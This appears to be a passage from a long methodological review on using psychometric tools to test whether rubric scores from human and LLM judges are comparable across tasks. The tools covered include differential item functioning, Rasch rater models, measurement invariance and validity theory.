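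Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, interpret DIF as a sign that an item also picks up a second quality, which does not prove that the item is faulty. Testers may keep the item if that quality belongs to the construct, but should remove it if it doesn't. If the rater failed some poems for lacking a satisfying close, the evaluator has to decide whether a satisfying close is part of completeness.

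### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

The oldest common method compares the odds of passing, which are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. Among the weaker outputs above, the odds are 25/25 = 1 for summaries and 30/60 = 0.5 for poems. Among the stronger outputs, they are 80/20 = 4 for summaries and 40/20 = 2 for poems. At both levels, the odds for summaries are twice those for poems.

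The Mantel–Haenszel method combines such comparisons across all levels of the matching score. At each level j, the analyst counts the summaries that pass (A) and fail (B), the poems that pass (C) and fail (D), and all the outputs together (T). The combined odds ratio is

α = Σ(AⱼDⱼ / Tⱼ) / Σ(BⱼCⱼ / Tⱼ).

For the table above, this gives (25 × 60/140 + 80 × 20/160) / (25 × 30/140 + 20 × 40/160), which is 20.7/10.4, or 2. A value of 1 would mean no DIF.

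The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts the ratio into Δ = −2.35 × ln α. By convention, DIF is negligible if the absolute value of Δ is below 1, moderate if it is from 1 to 1.5, and large if it is 1.5 or more. The invented example has Δ = −1.63, which counts as large. Cichrová and colleagues translate the cut-offs into probabilities. If members of the favoured group have a 50% chance of passing, equally able members of the other group have about a 39% chance at the first cut-off and 35% at the second.

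This method suits uniform DIF, in which the same group has the advantage at every level of quality. If poems have the advantage among weak outputs and summaries among strong ones, the two effects can cancel and leave α near 1.

### Logistic regression and item response models

Logistic regression can detect both patterns. The analyst models the log odds that an output passes as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG,

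where S is the matching score, and G is 0 for summaries and 1 for poems. The analyst first fits a model with S alone, then adds the task, then adds the product of the two, and checks at each step whether the fit improves significantly. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, because the gap between matched outputs changes with their quality. These two coefficients correspond to unequal intercepts and unequal loadings in the factor model.

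Suppose β₀ and β₂ are 0, β₁ is 1 and β₃ is −0.6. At S = 1, summaries pass 73% of the time and poems 60%. At S = −1, summaries pass 27% of the time and poems 40%. With equal numbers of outputs at the two levels, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio would be exactly 1, which indicates no differential functioning, even though the pass rates differ at both levels.

The item-response version replaces the matching score with a latent variable θ, which the software estimates together with everything else:

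ln(P / (1 − P)) = (a + γ)θ + d + δ.

For a reference task such as summaries, γ and δ are zero. Every other task has its own values, so the model can handle many tasks at once. A non-zero δ with γ at zero is uniform DIF, and a non-zero γ is non-uniform DIF. Wallin and Huang explain that this model has an advantage over matching on a total score because, even if no item has DIF, two groups with the same total may still differ in ability unless all items are equally sensitive to it. But to put all tasks on a common scale, the analyst again needs anchors, which are items assumed to work identically in every task.

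All three formulas are for yes-or-no scores. Cichrová and colleagues derived and tested their cut-offs only for these scores, and leave ratings such as 1 to 5 to future work.

### Cleaning the matching score

A total score is a poor basis for matching if some of its items have DIF. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, only 5% or 10% of the items had DIF. Yet when that DIF was very large and each group had 10,000 cases, the statistical tests also flagged up to 44% of the items without DIF, probably because the items with DIF had distorted the total scores. The effect sizes for the items without DIF were all negligible.

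The usual remedy is purification. In the two-step version that Henninger and colleagues describe, the analyst tests every item using the total score from all items, removes the items that show DIF, computes a new total from the rest, and tests every item again. The iterative version repeats this until two rounds in a row flag the same items. The analyst has to purify separately for each comparison, because items that work identically for old and young people may not work identically in two languages.

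Researchers differ on whether the item under test should count towards its own matching score. Wallin and Huang describe a "rest score" that leaves it out. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends keeping it in, because studies found that this made detection more accurate. The guide also warns that purification may work poorly for short scales, because each item removed makes the matching score less precise. For these scales, it suggests investigating the reasons for DIF qualitatively. Most fixed rubrics are similarly short. If an evaluator removed two of five dimensions, only three scores would be left for matching outputs.

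Purification also fails if the items it keeps are not the sound ones. Wallin and Huang show this with five items, which could be the five dimensions of a rubric. Suppose that raters are more generous to poems than to summaries of the same quality, by 0.6 logits (units of log odds) on conciseness and 0.8 on style, but equally strict with both on correctness, completeness and safety. An analyst who wrongly takes style as the anchor will conclude that raters of poems are 0.8 logits too harsh on correctness, completeness and safety and 0.2 too harsh on conciseness, and that the poems are 0.8 logits better than they are. This false account fits the scores exactly as well as the true one.

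*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that the problem is general. An analyst can add any constant c to one group's average on the latent variable and subtract a × c from each item's δ without changing the data the model predicts. One solution is to choose the version with the least total DIF. This recovers the truth in the example because three of the five dimensions have no DIF. It would fail if raters were more generous to poems on three dimensions, because the other two would appear to have DIF instead. Like the invariance tests, this method also cannot detect equal generosity to poems on all five dimensions.

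Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of anchor. In both accounts of the example, raters treat poems 0.8 units more generously on style than on correctness, relative to how they treat summaries. The evaluator can therefore be sure that the two dimensions do not behave alike across the tasks, but cannot tell which of them changed.

### What to match outputs on

The total over all dimensions is always available, but it matches outputs only on overall quality. Poems might really be less complete than summaries of the same overall quality, perhaps because good poets leave things out. The analysis would then flag completeness even if raters applied it the same way to both tasks. Wallin and Huang note more generally that a matching variable that omits part of the construct can create apparent DIF.

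If the rubric has several items on completeness, as in the design at the end of the previous section, the evaluator could instead match outputs on their total score on those items. The analysis would then show whether one item's wording works differently from the others, for instance whether "covers everything the user asked for" favours code, but not whether completeness as a whole changes meaning across tasks.

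Measures from outside the rubric avoid this circularity, and some DIF studies use them by matching students on an earlier test. For code, the evaluator could use the share of automated tests a program passes. But poems have no such tests, and nobody knows which poem is as good as a program that passes 80% of its tests. Matching outputs by the system that wrote them doesn't help either, because it assumes each system is equally good at both tasks. No single output belongs to both tasks, so the evaluator cannot match an output with itself.

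The remaining option is expert ratings, which are comparable across tasks only if the experts applied one standard to all of them, and they may not have. But expert ratings are enough to answer the narrower question of whether an LLM judge departs from the experts more in one task than in another. This question is more about the rater than the dimension, and answering it requires a model with a term for the rater.

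### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard model of this kind is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It concerns the choice between two neighbouring ratings, k − 1 and k:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the dimension, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the threshold for moving from k − 1 to k. (Earlier, α was the odds ratio and δ was a DIF effect.) All four are in logits, so they can be added and subtracted. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model to ratings of summaries, separately for human raters and LLM judges.

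For example, take an output with θ = 1.5, a dimension with δ = 0.4, a rater with α = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 between 3 and 4. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0, so the rater is equally likely to choose either score. For a rater who is one logit stricter, the log-odds are −1, and the chance of a 4 rather than a 3 falls to 27%.

If raters score overlapping sets of outputs, software can estimate all of these values together without penalising an output for being assigned to a strict rater. But the model makes strong assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list three: all raters are equally consistent, all items distinguish equally well between good and bad work, and a rater's severity is the same for every case. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability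 in Educational Assessment*, add that the model assumes that every rater is competent, meaning that better work always has a higher chance of passing. When they measured how well human raters told good essays from bad on four topics, the raters did best on "family" and worst on "sport", and individual raters differed in which topics they judged best. A fixed severity for each rater cannot represent these differences.

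### When a rater's severity depends on the task

To drop the assumption of constant severity, the analyst adds a term for each combination of rater j and condition m:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − αⱼ − τₖ − βⱼₘ

If the conditions are tasks, rater j's severity towards task m is αⱼ + βⱼₘ. A nonzero β is differential rater functioning. For example, a judge with α = 0.2 and a β of 0.5 for poems has a severity of 0.7 towards poems. Mignemi and colleagues give each rater a separate severity for every dimension and another for every case. An alternative is to estimate a rater's severity separately in each condition and compare the estimates.

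The ambiguity about anchors also applies here. Suppose judge A is 0.8 logits stricter with poems than with summaries, and judge B is 0.4 logits stricter. If no outside information fixes the quality of the poems, the model can treat the average, 0.6, as a real deficit in the poems. A then appears 0.2 logits too strict with poems, and B 0.2 too lenient. The 0.4 difference between the judges is correct, but the severity they share has been attributed to the poems. To detect that shared severity, the analyst has to fix θ from another source, such as human ratings.

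*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether judges' severity changes across tasks. Twelve LLM judges used the same five dimensions to score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, written in response to eight prompts. Strict judges were strict on nearly every prompt. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in total scores (a standard deviation of about 64 points on the exam's 0-to-1,000 scale), while changes in a judge's severity from one prompt to another accounted for only 1.0% (about 16 points).

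Severity was much less stable between the Brazilian essays and a collection of English ones. Relative to human raters, the judges' severity changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged 5 of 11 judges. But the two collections also differed in language, kind of essay, rubric and human raters. Sunkavalli also had the judges give the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones. This alone changed severity by between −0.79 and +0.41, so the different rubrics might explain much of the change in severity between the collections. Sunkavalli treats these comparisons as exploratory.

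The English essays came in four sets, each with its own scoring guide, and the judges' severity on them also varied with essay quality. In two sets, all 11 judges became stricter relative to the human raters as the essays got better. The third set did not show this pattern, and in the fourth, made up of long narratives, the typical judge became more lenient with better essays. This resembles non-uniform DIF, and adding a constant to each set's scores would not correct it.

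### Nine LLMs and a hate-speech questionnaire

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply these methods most fully to LLM raters. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments. Each rater answered ten items about a comment. These ranged from mild ones, such as whether its sentiment was negative or whether it was disrespectful or insulting, to extreme ones, such as whether it dehumanised a group or called for violence or mass killing. The last item asked directly whether the comment was hate speech. The corpus's makers had built the questionnaire with a Rasch model, so Sachdeva and Boudol could compare LLMs with an existing human scale. They tested nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open-weight models.

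Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the LLMs' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments almost as the human scale did (Spearman correlation 0.916). The items were less stable. Those on respect, insult and attack kept roughly their human spacing, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher than on the human scale, so a comment had to be worse before the LLMs would endorse them. The direct question about hate speech moved down the scale. To line up the two scales, they used the sentiment item as their only anchor. If LLMs read that item differently from people, every other item's position is off by the same amount, although the distances between items don't change.

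Individual comments suggest that the LLMs read the severe items more literally than the human raters did. One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of the human raters considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the LLMs. Another described violence against disabled people. The LLMs and the humans agreed that it was violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the LLMs said it called for mass killing.

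The thresholds showed a fault that the agreement statistics did not. On a working scale, each step up requires a worse comment than the step before, so the thresholds rise in order. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the LLMs' thresholds followed no consistent order, so at least one category was never the most likely answer for any comment. Yet the LLMs agreed well with one another on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). Raters can agree closely when they all jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", even though the options in between measure nothing. Human raters also had trouble with these options, and the human scale reduces all three items to two categories.

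Next, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments and items at their human values and estimated each LLM's severity, defined here as reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human. They then added a term for each pairing of an LLM with an item, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. All nine LLMs were readier to say yes to the direct hate-speech question than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly more reluctant than predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A single severity figure for each LLM would have averaged these opposite tendencies.

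Another analysis gave each LLM a separate term for each of 14 groups that the comments targeted, such as women or Muslims. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it predicted. Human ratings set the comments' positions on the scale, so the terms measure differences from the human raters, who may have had biases of their own.

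The order of the questions also mattered. When the prompt started with genocide and moved to the milder items, most LLMs became more reluctant to call comments hateful, although the change was significant for only four. The largest effect was for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84. This is equivalent to making the rater 0.61 logits stricter, since the natural logarithm of 1.84 is 0.61. Where the model had been equally likely to pick either answer, its chance of picking the more hateful one fell to 1/(1 + 1.84), or about 35%. The attack-or-defend and hate-speech items stayed at the end in both versions, and the reversed prompt left out an example explaining what dehumanising means, so order may not account for the whole shift.

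The LLMs' severity ranking changed little when they were asked one item at a time (a correlation of 0.854), but MiniMax M2.5 became 0.63 logits more lenient. A rubric's layout can therefore change how strict a rater is, even when the wording stays the same.

Sachdeva and Boudol varied the item and the group under attack, but every rating came from the same task, judging how hateful a social media comment is. The results show that an LLM's severity can depend on the dimension and the subject matter within one task. This makes it plausible that severity also changes between summaries and poems, but does not demonstrate it. Researchers could test this by replacing target groups with tasks in the same model, but they would need human ratings that are comparable across those tasks.

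### Significant differences and large ones

As with the chi-square test of invariance, significance here depends heavily on the amount of data. Henninger and colleagues simulated a difference of 0.4 logits on one item, which is negligible to moderate by the usual standards. Their method detected it 18% to 98% of the time, depending on the sample size.

Cichrová and colleagues illustrate the problem with a health survey of 180,553 children aged 11 or 15. Six of the eight symptoms showed significant DIF between the ages. It was negligible for backache (Δ = 0.66) but large for sleep problems, which about 83% of 15-year-olds with an average total score reported, against 70% of 11-year-olds with the same score. In simulations with 200 or fewer cases per group, most of the items that the tests wrongly flagged also appeared to have large DIF, so a large estimate from a few dozen poems may be due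 to chance.

This also affects how to read the counts in the hate-speech study. A third of the item terms were significant, against two thirds of the target-group terms. But Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the item terms from 70 comments and the target-group terms from 5,990, so the counts do not show that an LLM's severity depends more on the target group than on the item. Their charts also mark terms as significant at p < 0.1. At that level, about 9 of the 90 item terms and 13 of the 126 target-group terms would be significant by chance alone.

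Evaluators can better judge how much a shift matters by converting it into rubric points. For an output on the border between a 3 and a 4, a shift of 0.61 logits lowers the expected rating by about 0.15 points. The three dataset averages of the hint-giving model described earlier were 0.11 to 0.25 points apart, so this shift is larger than the smallest difference between them.

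## What the tests take for granted about quality and tasks

Invariance and DIF tests assume that an output's quality causes its scores. On this view, an answer gets high marks on every item about completeness because it is complete. The scores alone cannot show whether this assumption fits a given rubric, or whether a legal answer and a poem share any quality for the tests to compare.

### Causes and ingredients

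Measurement theorists call a construct reflective if it causes the scores on its items. For example, thermometers in one room rise together because the room gets warmer. A construct is formative if it is made up of its items. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up the units people drink as beer, wine and spirits. The total is correct whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine.

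Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, writes the simplest formative model as

η = x₁ + x₂ + x₃,

where the x's are the item scores and η is the construct. The factor model runs the other way, from η to the scores.

A failed invariance test means something different in each case. Suppose people in one country tend to drink all three kinds of alcohol or none, while people in another tend to drink only their favourite. The three items correlate in the first country but not in the second, so the test fails. If the construct were reflective, the failure would suggest that the questions measure different things in the two countries. Here it shows only that people combine drinks differently, and the researcher can still compare average consumption.

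Rubrics contain both kinds of construct. An overall score is formative if an evaluator calculates it as a weighted sum of five dimensions. That sum is no less valid if correctness and style rise together in code but not in poems. A failed test on the five dimensions therefore undermines the claim that they all reflect one underlying quality, but not necessarily the practice of adding them up.

Whether the factor model fits a single dimension depends on the items. Four rewordings of "does this answer cover everything the user needs?" are interchangeable, and one judgement should underlie the scores on all of them, so the model fits. Four requirements such as "names the filing deadline" and "lists the documents to gather" each cover a different part of completeness. A reply can meet one and miss another, and dropping one changes what completeness covers.

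Sokolov's own example comes from the World Values Survey, in which about 90,000 people in 60 countries rated how essential various things are to democracy. Three items described liberal ideas: free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. These showed configural invariance and partial metric invariance. Another three described authoritarian ideas: religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army taking over from an incompetent government, and people obeying their rulers. These failed even the configural test, and some loadings were negative. Sokolov attributes this to the several unrelated ways in which people can misunderstand democracy. A country's average religiosity explained 53% of the variation between countries on the religious authorities item, while state repression explained 64% on the army item. Answers can also be incomplete in unrelated ways, which would make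 completeness items behave like the authoritarian ones.

Calling a dimension formative doesn't make its scores comparable, though. Sokolov notes that a plain sum assumes error-free items that contribute equally and have the same scale and reference point in every country. Alcohol totals are comparable because a unit contains the same amount of ethanol in any drink. A rubric has no such common unit, so nobody knows how many missing documents in a legal answer equal one missing test in a bug fix. If the dimension has different components in each task, the sums don't even contain the same terms.

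Calling a measure formative can also become an excuse for dismissing invariance tests. When critics of these tests argued that measures of values are formative, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that the critics had given too little theoretical justification and had ignored how much harder formative measures are to validate. An evaluator should therefore decide which model applies before running the test, because, as *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) points out, the usual multi-group analysis gives no information about why invariance fails.

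Evaluators of AI seldom state which measurement model they assume. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that benchmark makers rely on asking many questions, which LLMs can answer without fatigue. Education and the social sciences have moved to a causal view, which focuses on what produced the answers.

### Whether "complete" can mean one thing everywhere

Suppose an evaluator defines completeness as covering what the request needs. One argument for treating this as a single quality across tasks is that many ordinary words keep their meaning when applied to different things. "Full" means the same for a cup and a fuel tank, though they hold very different amounts. Similarly, a reply about eviction that omits the deadline, a patch that misses one cause of the crash, and a poem about a grandmother's kitchen that leaves out the grandmother all lack something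 the user needed. On this view, the evidence of completeness differs because the requests need different things, and a rater who looked for the same evidence in all three would be misapplying the rubric.

Opponents can reply that the same problem arises with the word "needs" in the definition. The law and the tenant's situation determine what the reply needs, the program's intended behaviour determines what the patch needs, and convention and taste determine what the poem needs. If a poem breaks off on purpose, a defender of the single definition can say that it is complete because it needed no ending. But then a rater can find out what a poem needs only by judging whether it works as a poem, so completeness is no longer distinct from overall quality.

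Even where needs are easy to list, the definition doesn't supply a scale. If the eviction reply covers the deadline, the grounds for a defence and the documents, but not the exceptions, it meets three of four needs, or 75%. If the evaluator lists five exceptions separately, the same reply meets three of eight, or 38%. A patch that handles three of four causes of a crash also scores 75%, but whether it is as complete as the reply depends on how finely the evaluator divided the legal needs. Weighting the needs by importance would help only if the evaluator could compare the importance of a legal exception with that of a rare crash.

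Defenders of fixed rubrics have the better argument that a criterion can keep its meaning across tasks, but their opponents have the better argument that scores may not be comparable. A yes-or-no verdict on whether anything necessary is missing can mean the same thing for legal answers and bug fixes, because an expert can say what is necessary in both cases. Its meaning is much less secure for poems. For a 0.6-point difference on a five-point scale to mean the same thing across tasks, the units must also be equal, and a shared definition doesn't ensure that.

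Correlating scores across systems can partly check whether a rubric measures the same quality on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge, and some of that convergence should be specific to those benchmarks. Similarly, if completeness means the same thing in law and code, systems that write the most complete legal answers should tend to write the most complete bug fixes. If completeness scores on legal answers predict style scores on bug fixes just as well, the scores probably reflect only how strong each system is in general. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because a system can be more thorough on legal questions than on code.

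Repeating the ratings would not help, because each rater can be consistent while judging a different quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. They suggest investigating how annotators interpret the criteria, as well as using statistical tests.

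### Why the scores cannot separate difficulty from severity

Even if completeness is one quality, an evaluator who wants to compare tasks has to put them on one scale. In a simple model, a system's average score on a task is

average = θ − d − s,

where θ is the system's general ability, d is how much the task's difficulty lowers the quality of its work, and s is the raters' severity on that task. If a system averages 4.0 for legal answers and 3.4 for poems, as in the earlier example, the scores show only that d + s is 0.6 higher for poems, not how much of the 0.6 belongs to d and how much to s. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

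Exam boards face the same problem with two versions of an exam, and solve it by giving some pupils both versions or putting some of the same questions in both. An evaluator can't do the equivalent with very different tasks, because a response written for one, such as a sonnet, can't be graded as a response to another, such as a bug fix. The evaluator has to link the tasks some other way, and each possible way requires its own assumption.

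The easiest way to link tasks is to use the same raters, since one LLM judge can score every task. If the judge is equally strict with poems and legal answers, the whole 0.6 difference is due to quality. But equal strictness is the assumption in doubt, and adding raters doesn't help if all of them are too strict with poems.

Common systems are nearly as easy. If the same 50 systems attempt both tasks, and the evaluator assumes they are equally good at both on average, then the whole 0.6 gap is due to severity. This assumption is hard to defend, because developers may have trained their systems far more on code or factual questions than on poetry. An evaluator who relies on common raters makes the opposite error and attributes the whole gap to quality. Someone with both links still has to choose between them.

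Direct comparison avoids scores. Raters see a poem and a legal answer side by side and say which is more complete. With enough pairs, the evaluator can place all the outputs on one scale, if raters have a standard that covers both tasks. Contradictory choices would be evidence against a shared standard, for instance if raters prefer poem A to legal answer B, and B to poem C, but C to A. Consistent choices would be weaker evidence for one, because raters may be choosing the longer text each time. They may also have no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant.

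The last candidate is an outcome outside the rubric, such as how often users have to come back for something the answer left out. Suppose 20% of users come back after legal answers that score 4.0, and 20% also come back after poems that score 3.4. The evaluator could then treat those two scores as representing equal completeness. This assumes that an omission is equally likely to bring a user back in both tasks. A tenant who doesn't know the law may never notice that an exception is missing, and a reader who finds a poem thin may stop reading, so the outcome would need its own invariance test.

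These links depend on different assumptions, so agreement between several would be better evidence than any one alone, as long as they do not share a bias. For example, raters who favour long answers could distort both the scores and the direct comparisons.

### Whether comparison requires invariance

*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, by Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, states the standard view that comparisons of groups on a latent construct are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant. According to Bratt, an earlier review of the methods by Leitgöb and colleagues treats invariance as sufficient for comparison as well as necessary.

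Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, attacked the standard view using surveys of values. They argued that a main reason tests fail is that a group whose average is close to one end of a fixed scale has little room to vary. With scores from 1 to 5, an average of 3 allows a standard deviation of up to 2, but an average of 4.8 allows at most 0.87. If nearly every bug fix gets a 5 for completeness, the loading for bug fixes will tend to be low even if raters understand the word exactly as they do for legal answers, so a failed test would not be evidence that the meanings differ.

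Meuleman and colleagues answered that factor models for ordered categories, such as the threshold model described earlier, deal with scores near the end of a scale. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintained that the problem makes the standard tests inconclusive, and offered a mathematical proof. Evaluators therefore have reason to use a threshold model and to distrust a failed test if one task's scores cluster at the top. But when almost every output gets a 5, the scores provide little information even for a threshold model.

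Welzel and colleagues also proposed judging a measure by its links to other variables instead of by how its items correlate with each other. In an earlier exchange, published by Rudnev (2016) in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel had argued that scholars who demand internal coherence end up rejecting constructs that have strong links to other variables. By this standard, a rubric's completeness scores would count as valid if they predicted, for example, user satisfaction.

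Meuleman and colleagues object to this proposal because comparing such links across groups already assumes comparable measurement. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, used simulations and survey data to show that a biased measure can still produce the links that theory predicts. For example, if raters reward length and users like long answers, completeness scores will predict satisfaction even when raters ignore completeness. Correlations also cannot show whether scoring is more severe in one task than in the other, so even if scores predict satisfaction in both tasks, their averages may not be comparable.

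Welzel and colleagues also argue that national averages are safer than individual answers because errors cancel out. Sokolov separates the error in a person's answer into a random part and a part that everyone in the country shares. Averaging removes the random part but leaves the shared part. If raters are severe with all poems, their severity is a shared error in this sense, so averaging their scores would not remove it.

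Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whose 2023 critique Bratt discusses, raise the different objection that the choice of comparison is partly a matter of definition. When invariance fails, the difference between two groups varies from item to item. Medical researchers still report a drug's average effect when it varies between patients, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no reason to treat items differently.

Suppose poems score lower than summaries by 0.2 on correctness and 0.9 on completeness, the same on safety, and higher by 0.3 on both conciseness and style. The average difference is well defined, at −0.1. If the evaluator drops completeness because it behaves differently in the two tasks, the average becomes +0.1 and poems score higher than summaries. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would say that the evaluator has changed what the average measures and needs a substantive reason for doing so. They add that partial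 invariance can make this worse with more than two groups, because each pair of groups may be compared on different items.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument applies only partly to rubrics. They still require evidence from outside the statistics that the items are equivalent, such as a sound translation. A survey question stays the same across countries apart from its language, but it is unclear whether "complete" in a fixed rubric is still the same question when a rater applies it to a poem. An evaluator who accepts their position does not need the rubric to pass an invariance test, but still needs outside evidence that its items mean the same thing across tasks.

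Bratt's own study gives some support to both sides. It covers trust in other people and in political institutions, with 546,954 respondents from 39 countries in 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Political trust was only moderately invariant across countries. Yet in every round, plain national averages correlated at 0.983 or higher with estimates that the alignment method had corrected for non-invariance, so the correction made almost no difference to comparisons between countries. The exception was in comparisons between rounds within a country, where the correlation for political trust in Belgium was only 0.786. The plain averages' confidence intervals were also too narrow, judged by the alignment estimates. Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove either right, since both use the same answers and would share any distortion that affects all the items.

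The survey contained such a distortion. In one round during the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, while other countries showed no such fall. Bratt attributes the fall to people giving less flattering answers without an interviewer present. The invariance test did not detect the change. It flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust in that round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. This is a real example of the problem described earlier, in which the test misses a shift that all the items share.

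Passing the test is also too little for comparing single outputs, as Sočan (2026) shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*. Even with equal loadings and intercepts, a summary and a poem with the same total score can differ in expected quality, by

κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C.

Here κ is the average quality of poems minus that of summaries, and C is how far the score lies above the summaries' average, converted to units of quality. The reliabilities ω₁ (for summaries) and ω₂ (for poems) are the shares of the variance in total scores that quality explains. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.7 and poems are on average one unit worse than summaries. A poem is then expected to be 0.3 units worse than a summary with the same score, because a high score in a weaker group is more likely to be due to luck. A developer who trains on every output above a fixed score would therefore select weaker poems than summaries,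 even with a perfectly invariant rubric.

### What validity theory asks evaluators to show

The two camps are partly arguing about different uses of scores, which is where validity theory starts. Samuel Messick, an American psychologist, argued in the 1980s that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure in which the tester writes out each inference that leads from a performance to a conclusion, then defends each one with its own evidence.

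The claim that a system's legal answers are more complete than its poems might depend on four inferences. The first is that the raters applied the level descriptions as intended. The second is that other raters and prompts would have given similar averages. The third is that the averages in each task reflect completeness and not length or polish. The fourth is that a point on the scale means the same amount of completeness in both tasks. Reliability studies support the second inference, and the rest need other evidence. A claim that one system gives more complete legal answers than another doesn't need the fourth.

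Several groups have adapted these ideas to AI. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by completeness, the systematised concept is the explicit definition the evaluator chooses, the instrument is the rubric together with its raters, and the measurements are the scores. They note that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. For completeness, the skipped step would be deciding who determines what a request needs, how to weigh those needs, and whether a deliberate omission counts against an answer. People who know law or poetry but no statistics could take part in those decisions, which Wallach and colleagues count as a benefit of the framework.

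Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to start with the claim they want to make and then gather the kinds of evidence it requires, so a broad claim about an ability needs more evidence than a narrow claim about a test. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and recommend that benchmark makers define what they are measuring, measure only that, and justify the link between the score and the claim.

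In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the construct alone, such as a change of tone, and should change after an edit that alters the construct. The first condition isn't enough alone, because a judge that gives everything a 4 would meet it. They tested seven LLM judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach.

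The judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, at a setting where they kept it after 94.5% of the harmless ones. They noticed edits that widened a claim to new situations about 12 percentage points more often than edits that made a claim more certain, and all seven judges showed this pattern. A single "overclaiming" dimension on a rubric therefore covers at least two properties that judges do not detect equally well. If one task's outputs tend to overstate scope and another's tend to overstate certainty, the same judge will be more lenient with the second task, even though the definition of the dimension is the same.

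## Human assessors using one set of dimensions across exercises and courses

Employers applied fixed dimensions to very different tasks long before anyone evaluated chatbots. In an assessment centre, a type of selection procedure, job candidates work through exercises that imitate parts of the job, such as a role play with a struggling employee, a group discussion and a full inbox. After each exercise, trained assessors rate every candidate on dimensions such as communication, leadership and problem solving. Employers often average a candidate's communication ratings across the exercises and treat the result as a measure of how well that person communicates. An evaluator makes the same inference when averaging a system's completeness scores across legal answers, bug fixes and poems.

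Psychologists have doubted that inference for about 70 years, according to *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024). Assessment centers began in Germany around 1930 as a way to select officers. During the Second World War, the American intelligence service used a version of the method to choose spies. Psychologists rated the candidates on ten characteristics in an average of six exercises each.

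### The same dimension in different exercises

Suppose assessors rate candidates on communication and planning, once in a role play and once in a group discussion. If the communication ratings measure communication, the two sets should correlate, because people who communicate well in the role play should tend to do so in the discussion too. The communication and planning ratings from the role play should correlate less with each other, because they are meant to measure different things. Campbell and Fiske introduced this comparison in 1959 as multitrait-multimethod analysis, in which the dimensions are the traits and the exercises are the methods.

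Sackett and Dreher ran a factor analysis of assessment centre ratings in 1982 and found factors that matched the exercises instead of the dimensions. Many studies over the next two decades found that ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise generally correlated more strongly than ratings of the same dimension in different exercises. Researchers call this the exercise effect.

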